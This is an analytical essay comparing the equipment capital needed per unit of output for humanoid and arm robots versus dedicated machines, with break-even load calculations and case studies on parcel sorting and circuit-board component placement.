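# Output per Dollar of Equipment: General-Purpose Robots and Dedicated Production Machines

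## Output per machine and output per dollar of equipment

A self-reproducing industrial base would be a set of mines, power stations, factories and machines that makes everything it needs to grow, including the workers or robots that do its work. Present-day industry cannot do this because it cannot manufacture workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AI able to do people's cognitive work could also run robots, and that robots would supply the missing labor. Factories could then use their output to build more factories and robots, and growth would compound.

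John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy that produces its own inputs can grow. Later writers, including Robin Hanson in 2001 and Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek in 2023, estimated growth under full automation. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, deals most directly with manufacturing. It describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories. The machines reproduce collectively, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar expect many of the early machines to be humanoids, because most equipment today suits human bodies. They expect large gains later from equipment that doesn't have to.

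Factories already have some of that better equipment, such as presses, fillers and sorters that each do one job, often hundreds of times faster than a robot arm or a humanoid could. If robots build the factories that build more robots, does it matter that the robots are so much slower than these machines?

Robot speed matters to the extent that slow robots need more equipment for the same output. The more capital each unit of yearly output requires, the longer the industrial base takes to double. In the first part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a tenfold rise in the capital needs of mining and of oil and gas extraction cuts the fastest possible growth rate from 0.79 to 0.32 a year. But a slow robot can also be cheap, so speed alone doesn't determine output per dollar of equipment. In the third part of the series, growth is faster when production moves towards cheaper,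 shorter-lived capital and more labour.

### General-purpose robots and dedicated machines

A general-purpose robot is an arm or a humanoid that its owner can set to many different tasks by changing its program or its gripper. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), the yearbook of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), formally defines such an arm, called an industrial robot, as an automatically controlled manipulator with at least three axes of motion that is both reprogrammable and multipurpose. This means that a user can change its motions without altering the hardware (reprogrammable) and can adapt it to a different application by altering the hardware (multipurpose). About five million such robots were at work in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 that year, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

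A dedicated machine is equipment for one operation or a narrow family of products. Its mechanism may look much like a robot's, but it can do a narrower range of work. For example, a machine that places components on circuit boards moves a gripping head along several axes under program control, but Müller excludes dedicated circuit-board assemblers from the robot count, along with automated storage systems and equipment that only loads machine tools.

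In practice, many robot arms have also done only a narrow range of tasks. An engineer would program an arm for one job, and it stayed on that job for years. In The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived as AI transforms the factory*, Ben Armstrong of MIT describes manufacturers of that period as "stuck in a moment of time". The article reports that a change of code can now move a robot to another job. The buyer of a general-purpose robot gives up speed in return for that flexibility.

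### Capital per unit of output

Cycle time is the number of seconds from the start of one unit to the start of the next. It can be far shorter than the time the machine spends on each unit. A rotating machine with 100 stations may hold each unit for six seconds and still start a new one every 0.06 seconds, or 60,000 an hour. A robot that needs the same six seconds and handles one unit at a time makes 600 an hour. Working on many units at once is one common reason dedicated machines are so fast. It is also one reason their cost often rises less than their speed, since the stations share a frame, a drive and a controller.

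Throughput is the number of good units per hour. Installed cost is the price of the machine plus tooling (equipment specific to one product, such as the dies in a press), feeders, guarding, integration and commissioning. Utilization is the share of rated capacity that the owner uses over a year, so both breakdowns and a lack of orders lower it.

Capital per unit of output puts these together:

k = C / (q × H × u × y)

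Here C is the installed cost in dollars, q the rated output in units per hour, H the hours in the working year, u the utilization and y the share of units that are good. The denominator is one year's good output, so k is the number of dollars of equipment needed to make one good unit per year.

Output per dollar of equipment differs from the cost of a unit because it leaves out materials, energy, wages and how long the equipment lasts. Müller assumes a 12-year service life when estimating the world's robot stock, but expects some low-cost models to last less than five years. Two machines with the same k can therefore need replacing at different times. This matters less for a base of machines that doubles every year, because five years ago it was building only a thirty-second as many machines as it builds now.

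H and u must be chosen carefully, because a plant without human shifts could run much longer hours than present plants do. *The AI Industrial Explosion* distinguishes four levels of use: plants as they now operate; plants at full capacity within their existing shifts; plants staffed around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling; and plants that run all 168 hours of the week without stopping. Binder expects a robot-run economy to fall between the last two levels. If both kinds of equipment work in the same plant, H is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. Utilization can still differ between them, and much of what follows depends on that difference.

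In an invented example, a dedicated machine has an installed cost of $600,000 and makes 60,000 units an hour. A robot has an installed cost of $60,000 and makes 600 units an hour. Both run 8,000 hours a year at full load, and every unit is good, so u and y are both 1.

The machine makes 60,000 × 8,000 = 480 million units a year. Its k is $600,000 / 480 million = $0.00125, or $1.25 of equipment per thousand units a year. The robot makes 4.8 million units a year, so its k is $60,000 / 4.8 million = $0.0125, or $12.50 per thousand.

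One machine has 100 times the throughput of one robot, a speed ratio of 100. The capital ratio, which is the robots' capital per unit divided by the machine's, is 10. When hours, utilization and quality are equal, the capital ratio is the speed ratio divided by the ratio of installed costs (100 / 10). Matching the machine would take 100 robots, which would cost $6 million in total.

A speed ratio of 100 is compatible with almost any capital ratio. If the same machine cost $12 million, or 200 times as much as the robot, the capital ratio would be 0.5, meaning that the 100 robots needed to match its output would cost half as much as the machine.

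### Break-even load

The example assumed demand for 480 million units a year. Demand is often lower, and a buyer cannot order a tenth of a dedicated machine. Robots add capacity in smaller increments, so a factory that needs 6,000 units an hour can buy ten robots.

Let the machine run at utilization u while the robots stay fully loaded. The machine's capital per unit is then C_m / (q_m × H × u), which rises as u falls, and the robots' is C_r / (q_r × H), which does not change. Setting the two equal and solving for u gives

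u* = (C_m / q_m) / (C_r / q_r) = 1 / capital ratio

This is the break-even load. Above it the dedicated machine needs less capital per unit, and below it the robots do. With a capital ratio of 10 it comes to 10% of the machine's capacity:

| Load on the machine | Units per hour | Capital in the machine | Robots needed | Capital in robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60,000 | $600,000 | 100 | $6,000,000 |
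| 50% | 30,000 | $600,000 | 50 | $3,000,000 |
| 10% | 6,000 | $600,000 | 10 | $600,000 |
| 5% | 3,000 | $600,000 | 5 | $300,000 |

If the capital ratio is below 1, the formula gives a break-even load above 100%, so the robots need less capital even when the dedicated machine is fully loaded.

In the derivation, the robots are always busy, but real robots wait for parts and stop for faults. If they are busy only 80% of the time, their capital per unit rises by a quarter and the break-even load drops from 10% to 8%. But a robot with no work on one product can move to another, while a dedicated machine's spare capacity mostly goes unused.

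*Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* (Edwards, 2026) argues that a humanoid priced at several hundred thousand dollars pays off only in an operation that keeps it busy around the clock over several shifts, and that such an operation could get more throughput by spending the same money on specialized automation. Shaun Edwards's company, Plus One Robotics, works on parcel-handling robots and so has a commercial stake in the question. The argument is sound for a single high-volume task, where it restates the break-even rule. It is weaker for a workshop with twenty small tasks, because the robot can be busy all day while each of twenty dedicated machines would sit far below its break-even load. A young industrial base needs small numbers of many different parts, so it looks more like that workshop than like a parcel hub.

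### Errors that spoil the comparison

The capital ratio is only as accurate as the four or more numbers used to calculate it, and published comparisons contain a few recurring errors in these numbers.

One mistake is to treat a rated speed as a sustained speed. A data sheet gives a machine's speed when nothing jams, no one is changing the tooling and parts arrive on time. If the invented machine averages 60% of its rated speed over the year while the robots sustain theirs, the capital ratio falls from 10 to 6. Robot demonstrations also overstate sustained speed. Edwards puts the best humanoid demonstrations in parcel sorting at around 1,000 picks an hour "in controlled conditions", against 1,300 to nearly 3,000 for specialized robots "depending on the application", but neither figure is a yearly average. Edwards also expects people to keep stepping in whenever a robot meets something unusual,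 and any time a robot spends waiting for help should be counted in u.

Using the robot's price as the cost of the equipment causes larger errors. The world market for industrial robot installations reached a record $16.7 billion, according to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), and Francis (2025), in *Global robot demand in factories 'doubles over 10 years'*, gives 542,000 robots installed in 2024. If the two figures refer to the same year, as seems likely, the average robot cost about $31,000. A working installation costs much more. Soska (2010), in *Guidelines for accurate budgeting for industrial robot systems*, puts the robot at around 25% of the total and describes an aerospace company that bought a $100,000 robot and ended up spending $400,000. His worksheets include the gripper, fencing, foundations, compressed air, operator training and spare parts. Inbolt's *What are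 Integration Costs?* quotes a director at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman, who gives a rule of thumb of four to six times the robot's price. An engineering firm's guide, *Industrial Robot Integration*, gives a lower estimate, with the arm and its controller making up 30–40% of installed cost. Together, these sources imply that an installation costs roughly 2.5 to 6 times as much as the robot, or about $78,000 to $186,000 for a $31,000 robot.

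Suppose the hypothetical robot's $60,000 cost consists of $15,000 for the arm and $45,000 for everything else. Counting only the arm would lower the capital ratio from 10 to 2.5 and make it seem that the dedicated machine needs a 40% load to break even, when it needs only 10%.

AI might shrink the multiple by making robots easier to set up. The IFR says alongside its 2026 figures that easier programming and integration are already reducing deployment costs. Stieler (2026) is more sceptical in *Report finds that while 500k+ robots were installed last year*, noting that collaborative robots, the small arms that work beside people, were supposed to make the specialist integrator unnecessary but did not, because even simple robots need peripheral equipment, a risk assessment and knowledge of the process. The cost shares in *Industrial Robot Integration* also suggest a limit to the savings. Even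 if controls work, programming, commissioning and training cost nothing, the arm, gripper, fixtures and guarding would together cost about twice as much as the arm alone, at the midpoints of the guide's ranges. A humanoid at an existing human workstation might need fewer fixtures, which is a large part of the case for the human shape.

Another problem is that many humanoid prices are forecasts. Binder cites $13,500 for a child-sized model from the Chinese maker Unitree and a reported target of $20,000 for Tesla's full-size Optimus, and uses $30,000 in his own calculations. Forethought uses $100,000, and the developer in Edwards's article said several hundred thousand. The highest of these prices is more than ten times the lowest, and the capital ratio is directly proportional to the price used.

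The remaining error is comparing different work as if it were the same, which is the hardest error to spot because the numbers may all be correct. Soska notes that industrial robots do very well where parts arrive in a consistent orientation, but something has to orient them. If a dedicated machine takes its parts from a feeder in fixed positions while an arm picks them out of a loose pile, the arm is also doing the feeder's job. A fair comparison either adds the feeder's cost to the machine's or gives the arm a feeder as well. It starts with the same parts in the same condition, ends with the same product, and includes all the equipment in between.

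A related mistake is to credit a robot with another machine's output. The IFR's largest group of applications, handling and machine tending, covers robots that assist an operation without carrying it out. When an arm feeds sheet metal to a press, for example, the two may turn out hundreds of finished parts in an hour, but the press forms them.

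## Parcel sorting: humanoids and automatic sorters

A parcel center receives truckloads of mixed parcels and sends each parcel down the chute for its destination. Machines do most of the carrying, but in many centers people still pick parcels out of a pile and lay them on the machine one by one. In 2026 two companies, one in California and one in Guangzhou, China, gave that job to humanoids. Their robots are slower than specialized equipment, but the gap is much smaller than the hundredfold gap in the invented example above.

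### The 2026 demonstrations

Figure, a Californian robot maker, livestreamed its Figure 03 humanoids at a conveyor belt. A robot had to find each package's barcode, pick up the package and put it down with the barcode facing the belt. The company planned to stop after eight hours but let the test continue. heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that the robots handled 249,560 packages in 200 hours. That is 1,248 an hour, or one every 2.9 seconds.

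This rate was for one position at the belt, which three robots took turns filling. A Figure 03 battery lasts about four hours. When a robot's battery ran low, another robot took over and the first went to a wireless charger. There may have been more than three robots in all, since heise names them as Bob, Jim and Rose, while Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* lists Bob, Frank and Gary on the first day. The number of robots matters because a buyer also has to pay for the ones that are charging.

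Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, reported no failures, but he evidently meant breakdowns, not mistakes. heise mentions a dropped package and others that a robot didn't place correctly. According to Humanoid.guide's summary of her criticisms, the roboticist Ayanna Howard saw barcodes facing the wrong way and a package knocked off the belt. The best available guide to the error rate is Figure's *Scaling Helix*, a 2025 report on the company's previous model. That robot took 4.05 seconds per package and turned the label the right way 92–95% of the time. If the newer robots oriented labels equally well, they correctly handled about 1,150 to 1,190 packages an hour.

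It is less certain that the robots worked without human help. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that the company described the run as autonomous, but TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reports that some viewers doubted it. If people were steering the robots remotely, the package count would still show how fast the hardware can work, but it would not be evidence that the robots save any labor.

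Figure also had one robot compete against an intern named Aime for ten hours. ProPakistani's *human intern beats humanoid robot at its own game* (2026) reports that Aime sorted 12,924 packages and the robot sorted 12,732, or 2.79 and 2.83 seconds per package. The robot took the lead around the fifth hour, when Aime went to the bathroom, but later lost it. Aime won by only 1.5%, and the robots kept up nearly the same pace for 200 hours, which no single person could do.

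The Guangzhou robots come from RobotEra, a Beijing company, and work for China Post. They turned parcels the other way, label up, according to *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 潮新闻. RobotEra told reporters that its robots had reached more than 85% of human efficiency and could feed at most 1,200 parcels an hour. Xinhua's *China's AI Robots Sort Up to 1,200 Parcels an Hour* (2026) gives the same maximum in its headline.

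Luo (2026), in *Humanoid robots introduced to Guangzhou parcel-sorting lines for 24/7 operations*, describes a test at the city's Jianggao center in which eight robots were feeding 800 parcels an hour. The center aimed to reach 1,600 by the second quarter of 2027, which would nearly match human workers. Luo doesn't specify whether 800 is the rate for one robot or all eight, but the comparison with human workers only makes sense for one. If the rate is per robot, the robots were working at no more than half of human speed in August 2026, well short of RobotEra's 85%.

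China Post has nevertheless expanded its use of the robots. Jianggao was awaiting five more in August, and in November Gasgoo's *45 Robotera M7 Embodied Robots Start Work at China Post in Hangzhou* (2026) reported a much larger deployment in another city.

In the best demonstration, Figure's robots exceeded Edwards's estimate of 1,000 picks an hour by about 25% for eight days. The rate at Jianggao, the only one of these from a working mail center, was below the estimate.

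### How an automatic sorting line works

Sorting machinery was common in Chinese parcel centers before humanoids arrived. Siemens' promotional article *今年“双 12* (2020) describes singulators, modular belts and cross-belt sorters as standard equipment there. Siemens supplies motors and software for such lines. Designs differ, but a typical line works as follows.

Parcels come off the truck in a heap, and conveyors carry them to the singulator, a bed of many short belts, each with its own motor. Cameras above the bed locate the parcels, and a controller speeds up the belts under one parcel and slows those under its neighbors, so parcels that arrived side by side leave in single file with gaps between them.

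The line of parcels then passes through a scanning tunnel. Cameras read the labels from above and from the sides, and another camera reads the underside through a narrow gap between two belts. A computer looks up each parcel's destination and assigns the parcel to a chute.

Next, a short belt accelerates the parcel and releases it onto a passing empty carriage. The carriages of a cross-belt sorter form a closed loop, and each has a small belt on top that runs at right angles to the direction of travel. When the carriage reaches the right chute, its belt starts and moves the parcel off sideways. Some other sorters use trays that tip instead. If no camera could read the label, the parcel goes round again or drops into a chute where a person deals with it.

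The loop's capacity depends on its speed and the spacing of its carriages. At 2 meters a second with a carriage every 0.6 meters, for example, 12,000 carriages pass a given point in an hour. If 80% of them carry parcels, the loop sorts 9,600 parcels an hour.

### The task that a scanner removes

The humanoid takes parcels from a pile and puts them on the line, and the sorter carries them to their chutes. Because these are different jobs, the ratio of 9,600 to 1,248 doesn't mean that a sorter is about eight times as fast as a humanoid at the same work. At Figure's rate, a loop of this size would need eight humanoids working at once to keep it supplied.

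The first American customers are buying humanoids for this purpose. Catalyst Brands (2026), the owner of JCPenney, announced that Figure's robots would start by helping workers with an automatic pouch sorter at its distribution center in Reno, Nevada. The center had a $40 million infrastructure update in 2024. That sum covers more than a sorter, so it isn't the sorter's price, but it shows how much equipment was in place before the humanoids came.

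A humanoid competes with any other equipment that could get parcels from the pile onto the line with their addresses known. *Will Parcel Sorting Part-Time Jobs Disappear?*, in The Asia Business Daily, explains that Figure's robots turned barcodes down because the reader sat below the belt. The robots in Guangzhou turned labels up, presumably because the reader there hangs overhead. In both places the robot spends part of its 2.9 seconds or more turning the label toward a scanner that reads only one side. A tunnel with cameras on every side reads the label wherever it is, so the parcel doesn't have to be turned, an advantage of dedicated machinery that a speed ratio doesn't capture.

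Moulin (2025), in *Beyond the humanoid hype*, makes a similar point about washing dishes. Few people would choose a humanoid over a dishwasher for that job. A dishwasher sprays a whole rack at once, which eliminates the separate scrubbing step rather than speeding it up. Someone who timed a robot at the sink and then looked for a machine that scrubs faster would miss the better design.

The tunnel can't handle every parcel, though. If the label on a loose plastic bag is creased or folded under, no camera can read it from any angle. Figure's robots learned to pat such bags flat before scanning, according to *Scaling Helix*. Xinhua reports that the robots in Guangzhou also pick out irregular items. Small, soft parcels that arrive in a tangle can be hard for a singulator to separate, which may be why Jianggao is testing its robots on small parcels.

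### The capital needed to feed a sorter

Specialized parcel-picking robots are the closest match to a humanoid, because they also take parcels out of a pile one at a time. Most are arms with a gripper, cameras and software for parcels only, which makes them dedicated equipment in practice. Edwards gave their speed as 1,300 to nearly 3,000 picks an hour, only 1.04 to 2.4 times Figure's 1,248.

Edwards gives no price for these robots, but the estimated cost of an average arm installation, $78,000 to $186,000, is a rough substitute. At the midpoints of the cost and throughput ranges, an installation costs $132,000 and handles 2,150 parcels an hour, or $61 of equipment for each parcel per hour of capacity.

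For humanoids, both the price and the number of robots needed to fill one place are less certain. Moulin gave prices of $50,000 to $250,000 in 2025, while Binder's calculations use $30,000 and Forethought's use $100,000. American buyers may have trouble getting the lowest of these prices, because the cheapest humanoids are Chinese and, as Edwards notes, the US communications regulator has moved to ban their import. Figure's demonstration used three robots per place. One would be enough if it could run from a cable or swap batteries in seconds, which seems possible for a robot that stands still all day.

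The table combines these prices with Figure's rate of 1,248 parcels an hour.

| Price of one humanoid | Humanoids per place | Capital per hourly parcel | Capital ratio | Break-even load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 1 | $24 | 0.4 | above 100% |
| $30,000 | 3 | $72 | 1.2 | 85% |
| $100,000 | 1 | $80 | 1.3 | 77% |
| $100,000 | 3 | $240 | 3.9 | 26% |
| $250,000 | 1 | $200 | 3.3 | 31% |
| $250,000 | 3 | $601 | 9.8 | 10% |

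The specialized robot's cost and speed are also uncertain. Pairing the cheapest installation with the fastest rate would multiply every ratio by about 2.3, and pairing the most expensive with the slowest would divide it by the same amount. At Jianggao's 800 parcels an hour, the ratios would all rise by another 56%. The table also leaves out the cost of installing the humanoids, which favors them. It favors the specialized robot by leaving out the multi-side scanner that robot may need if it doesn't turn the parcels itself.

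Even with this uncertainty, the ratios are low, from about 0.4 to 10. They depend far more on a humanoid's price and charging time than on the difference in speed. A humanoid that cost $30,000 and never left its station would need less capital than the specialized robot, even though it is slower.

The other alternative is a singulator with a scanning tunnel, which is stronger because it handles many parcels at once. The available figures are only enough to calculate its break-even price. To supply the example loop with 9,600 parcels an hour, a center would need eight places for humanoids, and so 8 to 24 robots. These would cost $240,000 to $720,000 at $30,000 each, or $800,000 to $2.4 million at $100,000 each. Those totals are the break-even prices for automatic feeding equipment of the same capacity. If that equipment cost $1 million, the capital ratio of humanoids to automatic equipment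 would be 0.24 to 0.72 with $30,000 robots and 0.8 to 2.4 with $100,000 robots.

Few parcel centers run at full load all year. Guangzhou's handles about 6.5 million items on an ordinary day and more than 10 million at its peak, according to Xinhua, so equipment big enough for the peak runs at no more than 65% of its capacity on an ordinary day. The break-even load, below which humanoids need less capital than specialized robots, is 26% for $100,000 humanoids that work in threes and 77% for those that work singly. At 65%, specialized robots would therefore need less capital than humanoids working in threes, but more than humanoids working singly. This assumes that the spare humanoids are used for other work on quiet days; otherwise, the load makes no difference to the comparison.

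### The case for each

Almost everyone who argues about this in public sells one kind of equipment or the other. Figure says of the Reno deployment that humanoids are the only robots that can fit seamlessly into an existing distribution center. Its customer there, Catalyst Brands, isn't neutral either, since the investment firm Brookfield holds stakes in both companies. On the other side, Moulin and Edwards both sell specialized equipment, Moulin as the head of Exotec, which makes warehouse robots.

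A humanoid can take over a person's place at a belt with little rebuilding. Figure goes too far in saying that only a humanoid can, because an arm on a stand can often fit beside an existing belt too. The humanoid's advantage over the arm is that it can easily be moved elsewhere when the work changes.

Teaching the robot something new also seems to take fairly little data. In *Scaling Helix*, Figure increased the human demonstrations in its training data from 10 hours to 60. The time per package fell from 6.84 seconds to 4.31, and the share of correctly turned labels rose from 88.2% to 94.4%. With only a few extra examples, the same system then learned to hand packages to a person. The packages included boxes, padded envelopes and soft plastic bags. These results come from the company's own tests, but the later livestream makes the speeds believable.

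The robots are also getting faster. They took 4.05 seconds per parcel in the 2025 report and 2.83 seconds in the contest with Aime, which raises hourly output by 43%. At an unchanged price, that alone cuts the capital ratio by 30%. Further gains of this size will be harder if the robot still handles one parcel at a time, because it has to reach for, grip and release each one.

The humanoid is best suited to a small depot. If a depot had to feed 400 parcels an hour, one humanoid could do the work in a third of each hour and recharge between batches, so the depot wouldn't need a second or third robot. At $100,000, the humanoid would cost less than a $132,000 specialized installation, which would run at 19% of capacity. A singulator with a scanning tunnel would suit such a depot even less.

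Moulin accepts that humanoids could make sense where tasks vary widely and the space was designed for human bodies, provided the robots get much cheaper and more capable. But he argues that large warehouses are the opposite, with predictable and repetitive work. He writes that most makers of specialized systems promise that their equipment will pay for itself in about five years. That figure is hard to compare with the ratios above, because payback depends on the wages a machine saves, and an economy in which robots do all the work has no wages to save.

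Such an economy would also build most of its buildings from scratch. If its industrial base doubled every year, about half of its sorting halls would be less than a year old at any time. A humanoid's ability to fit into an old hall is worth a lot to JCPenney's owner today, but it would be worth much less to a builder who could include a singulator and a scanning tunnel in the plans for a new one.

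## Circuit boards: robot arms and component placement machines

Electronic components suit a dedicated machine much better than parcels do, because they reach the factory in standard packages lined up on reels of tape, while parcels vary in shape and arrive in a heap. Machines place nearly all the components on a modern circuit board, including some that are barely visible. Later in the same factory, however, people still plug in cables, drive screws and fit flexible parts.

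### How a placement machine works

Most modern components are surface-mount parts, which sit on top of the board instead of having pins that go through it. A printer first spreads solder paste on the board's metal pads. A conveyor then carries the board into the placement machine, where a camera finds the board's exact position from reference marks on its surface.

Tape feeders alongside the machine supply the components. Each feeder holds a reel of tape with one component per pocket, always the same way up. It advances the tape by one pocket whenever the machine takes a part, so the machine never has to search for the next one.

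A gantry, or overhead frame, moves a placement head between the feeders and the board. The head has several nozzles that pick up components by suction. A camera then photographs each component, and a computer works out how far it is off-center or rotated. The head corrects the error as it presses the component into the sticky paste. An oven later melts the paste to form the joints.

The SIPLACE V, which the equipment maker ASMPT introduced in 2025, places up to 105,000 components an hour, according to fineeng.eu. That is one every 0.034 seconds. ASMPT's *Entering the SIPLACE V era* (2025) rates the machine's fastest head at 52,500 components an hour, a more versatile one at 28,000, and one for large, heavy parts at 6,000. The machine takes up only 1.1 by 2.4 meters of floor. Panasonic's *NPM-GH* lists a similar top speed, with two heads that can each place up to 55,500 components an hour.

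### Rated speed and real boards

Makers measure these speeds under favorable conditions. In 2002 IPC, an electronics industry association, published a common test called IPC-9850. *Understanding IPC-9850*, in Circuits Assembly, explains that the test board is 200 millimeters square and can carry a simple grid of 400 identical capacitors. If all the feeders hold the same part, several nozzles can pick up parts at once, which is almost never possible when building a real product.

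Makers also publish speeds from their own benchmarks, which can be even higher. ASMPT's *SIPLACE X S* lists one older machine at 172,000 components an hour on the company's benchmark and 146,000 on the IPC test, or 15% less.

Real boards slow the machine further. They need many different components, some of which require slower heads, and the machine stops placing while one board leaves and the next arrives. On a board with few components, it may hardly reach full speed before it stops again. I-Connect007's *What is Your Real Output?* gives a rule of thumb that actual speed is 60% of the IPC speed, which is 60% of the maximum, so actual speed is 36% of the maximum. ASMPT's IPC and maximum ratings are closer together, so taking 60% of its IPC speed gives 51% of the maximum.

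IPC tried to make the test more realistic. According to eeNews Europe's *IPC-9850A SMT placement characterization standard simplifies comparison of placement equipment*, the revised version uses boards with five types of component. But I-Connect007 reports that almost no one adopted it, apparently because the results were so much lower that makers didn't want to publish them.

A machine can occasionally place components faster on a real board than in the IPC test. Sjef van Gastel, who wrote the Circuits Assembly article, describes a machine with an IPC speed of 121,000 components an hour and a calculated speed of 148,000 on a phone line. The phone panel was narrower than the test board, so the heads traveled less, and it had 1,200 components, so the machine spent a smaller share of its time changing boards. However, van Gastel worked for the machine maker Assembléon, and a phone panel is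 an unusually favorable case. The estimates below assume that a machine averages half its rated speed.

### A robot arm doing the same work

The fastest common robot arm for light assembly is the SCARA, whose joints swing horizontally while a shaft at the end moves up and down. ABB (2022) gives a cycle time of 0.31 seconds for its IRB 920T. Makers usually measure cycle time by moving the arm 1 inch up, 12 inches across, 1 inch down and back again, according to Assembly Magazine. Few arms can sustain that pace. Assembly Magazine reports that one model completes the move in 0.26 seconds but needs 0.45 seconds when running continuously, which is 8,000 cycles an hour.

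Even the slower figure covers only motion. The arm also has to grip the component, check its position and place it accurately. Factories mainly use arms for odd-shaped components that placement machines can't handle, such as large parts with pins that must go into holes.

*Meta-learning enhanced adaptive robot control strategy for automated PCB assembly* (2025) describes how an arm inserts one such part, a power transistor. The gripper clamps the transistor by turning a metal needle into a hole in it, and the arm carries it to the board and tries to push its pins into their holes. If the pins miss, a force sensor detects the failure from the board's resistance. Components already on the board can block the gripper or the camera's view.

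In *Self-supervised deep visual servoing for high precision peg-in-hole insertion* (2022), an arm took five kinds of component from fixtures and vibrating feeders. It learned to correct its aim from camera images, which took about 25 minutes of setup for each kind. The cameras saved time when the total error in position was above roughly 0.2 millimeters. That error is larger than the smallest components the SIPLACE V places, which are 0.16 millimeters long.

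The estimates below use an assumed time of two seconds per component for an arm taking small parts from tape feeders, or 1,800 components an hour. This is more than four times as long as the motion alone takes, but inserting pins could easily take longer than two seconds.

### Where the speed comes from

The comparison uses Fuji's NXT III as the placement machine because its speeds and a price are available. It consists of narrow modules side by side on a shared base, each with its own head. Fuji's *NXT III Specifications* rates a module with the 24-nozzle head at 35,000 components an hour, so four modules are rated at 140,000. At half speed, they place 70,000 an hour, which is 39 times the arm's 1,800.

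One of Fuji's heads accepts different nozzle sets, so we can estimate how much of this ratio comes from carrying many parts at once. QY-SMT's *NXT III* lists 25,000 components an hour with 12 nozzles, 11,000 with four and 4,700 with one. A trip with 12 components takes about 1.7 seconds, a little over twice the 0.77 seconds for a single component, but delivers 12 times as many.

Adding nozzles eventually increases speed very little, because the head still has to place the components one by one. On Panasonic's machine, a 16-nozzle head is only 9% faster than an 8-nozzle one.

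The ratio of 39 breaks down as follows:

| Source of the difference | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Four modules working side by side | 4 / 1 | 4 |
| 24 nozzles on each head instead of one | 35,000 / 4,700 | 7.4 |
| Faster handling of each single component | 4,700 / 1,800 | 2.6 |
| Time lost on real boards | half of rated speed | 0.5 |

The nozzle factor is probably too high, because the single-nozzle set is also meant for large parts, which the head may have to move more gently. In van Gastel's example, a machine with 20 small placement robots averages about 6,000 components an hour per robot. Using that figure instead of 4,700 would lower the nozzle factor to 5.8 and raise the handling factor to 3.4.

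The handling factor comes more from the time the arm spends gripping, checking and aligning components than from the length of its moves. A SCARA can swing a foot across and back in 0.45 seconds, which is less time than Fuji's head takes to complete a trip with one component. A better gripper and camera could therefore narrow the gap, especially if the arm also had tape feeders. The larger factor of 7.4 would remain unless the arm carried many components at once, which would make it close to a placement head.

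### What the machines cost

In 2018 a Chinese contract manufacturer preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong budgeted HK$16.6 million for six four-module placement machines that appear to be NXT IIIs. That is about $352,000 per machine, or $88,000 per module. It also planned to buy three six-axis robot arms for its warehouse at about $90,000 each, nearly the same price as one placement module.

The budget doesn't mention feeders. Each module has room for 20, so a full four-module machine holds 80. At an assumed $1,000 each, they raise the machine's total cost to $432,000, as much as 4.8 arms. The arms would need feeders too, but leaving out their cost makes little difference because dozens of arms could share 80 feeders.

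With a speed ratio of 39 and a cost ratio of 4.8, the capital ratio is about 8. The printer, oven and inspection machines don't affect it, because a line with arms would need them as well. In the manufacturer's budget for two new lines, the placement machines made up 77% of the cost.

The next table shows how the result changes with the arm's speed and the kind of component. The figures for large components are based on Fuji's H02F head, which is rated at 6,700 components an hour.

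| Components | Arm's time for each | Speed ratio | Capital ratio | Break-even load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.45 s (motion only) | 9 | 1.8 | 55% |
| Small | 0.77 s | 15 | 3.1 | 32% |
| Small | 2 s | 39 | 8.1 | 12% |
| Small | 5 s | 97 | 20 | 5% |
| Large | 2 s | 7 | 1.6 | 64% |
| Large | 5 s | 19 | 3.9 | 26% |

For small components, the machine needs less capital even if the arm spends no time on gripping or checking. A SCARA would probably cost less than the six-axis arms in the budget, but even at half their price, the capital ratio would still be 4 when the arm takes two seconds. The machine's advantage is much smaller for large components, because its head carries only one or two at a time and loses most of the benefit of having many nozzles.

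The machine is also better suited to small factories than the break-even load of 12% makes it look. Fuji's shorter base holds two modules, which with their feeders cost as much as 2.4 arms, so the small machine is cheaper once the work needs a third arm. Boards of all kinds use the same standard packages, so the machine can build a different board after a change of program and feeders. A factory can therefore use a placement machine's full capacity by combining orders for dozens of products. ASMPT recommends a line of three SIPLACE V machines for consumer electronics with "high volumes and frequent product changes".

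### The G2 trial at a tablet factory

Finished boards go on to final assembly, where workers join them to batteries, screens and cases and test the result. In April 2026 the Shanghai company AgiBot tried its G2 robots at this stage of production in a Nanchang factory owned by Longcheer, a contract manufacturer of tablets. The G2 has two arms on a wheeled base. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports that the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours, about 285 an hour, without an error.

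The robot loaded tablets into test equipment and did no assembly or testing itself. According to Our Today's *Chinese humanoid robots deployed on assembly lines for precision tasks* (2026), it took a tablet from a conveyor, turned, and put it in a test box, and it set faulty tablets aside for staff to collect. AGIBOT (2026) says the robots also sorted the tablets after the test.

The reported speeds are hard to reconcile with the output of 2,283 tablets. Both news reports give a time of 18 to 20 seconds per operation, so one robot could complete only 1,440 to 1,600 operations in eight hours. Either several robots contributed or each operation covered more than one tablet. Our Today reports that four robots worked the shift. If they shared the work equally, each handled about 71 tablets an hour and was busy for around 40% of the time.

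The claims about errors also vary. AgiBot reported a success rate of over 99%, not 100%, with "minimal human intervention" and less than 4% of the robots' time lost to stoppages over 140 hours. In a longer trial in June, eight robots loaded and unloaded tablets around the clock for six days, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The trials are good evidence that the robots can keep a test station running, but weaker evidence of how much one robot can do.

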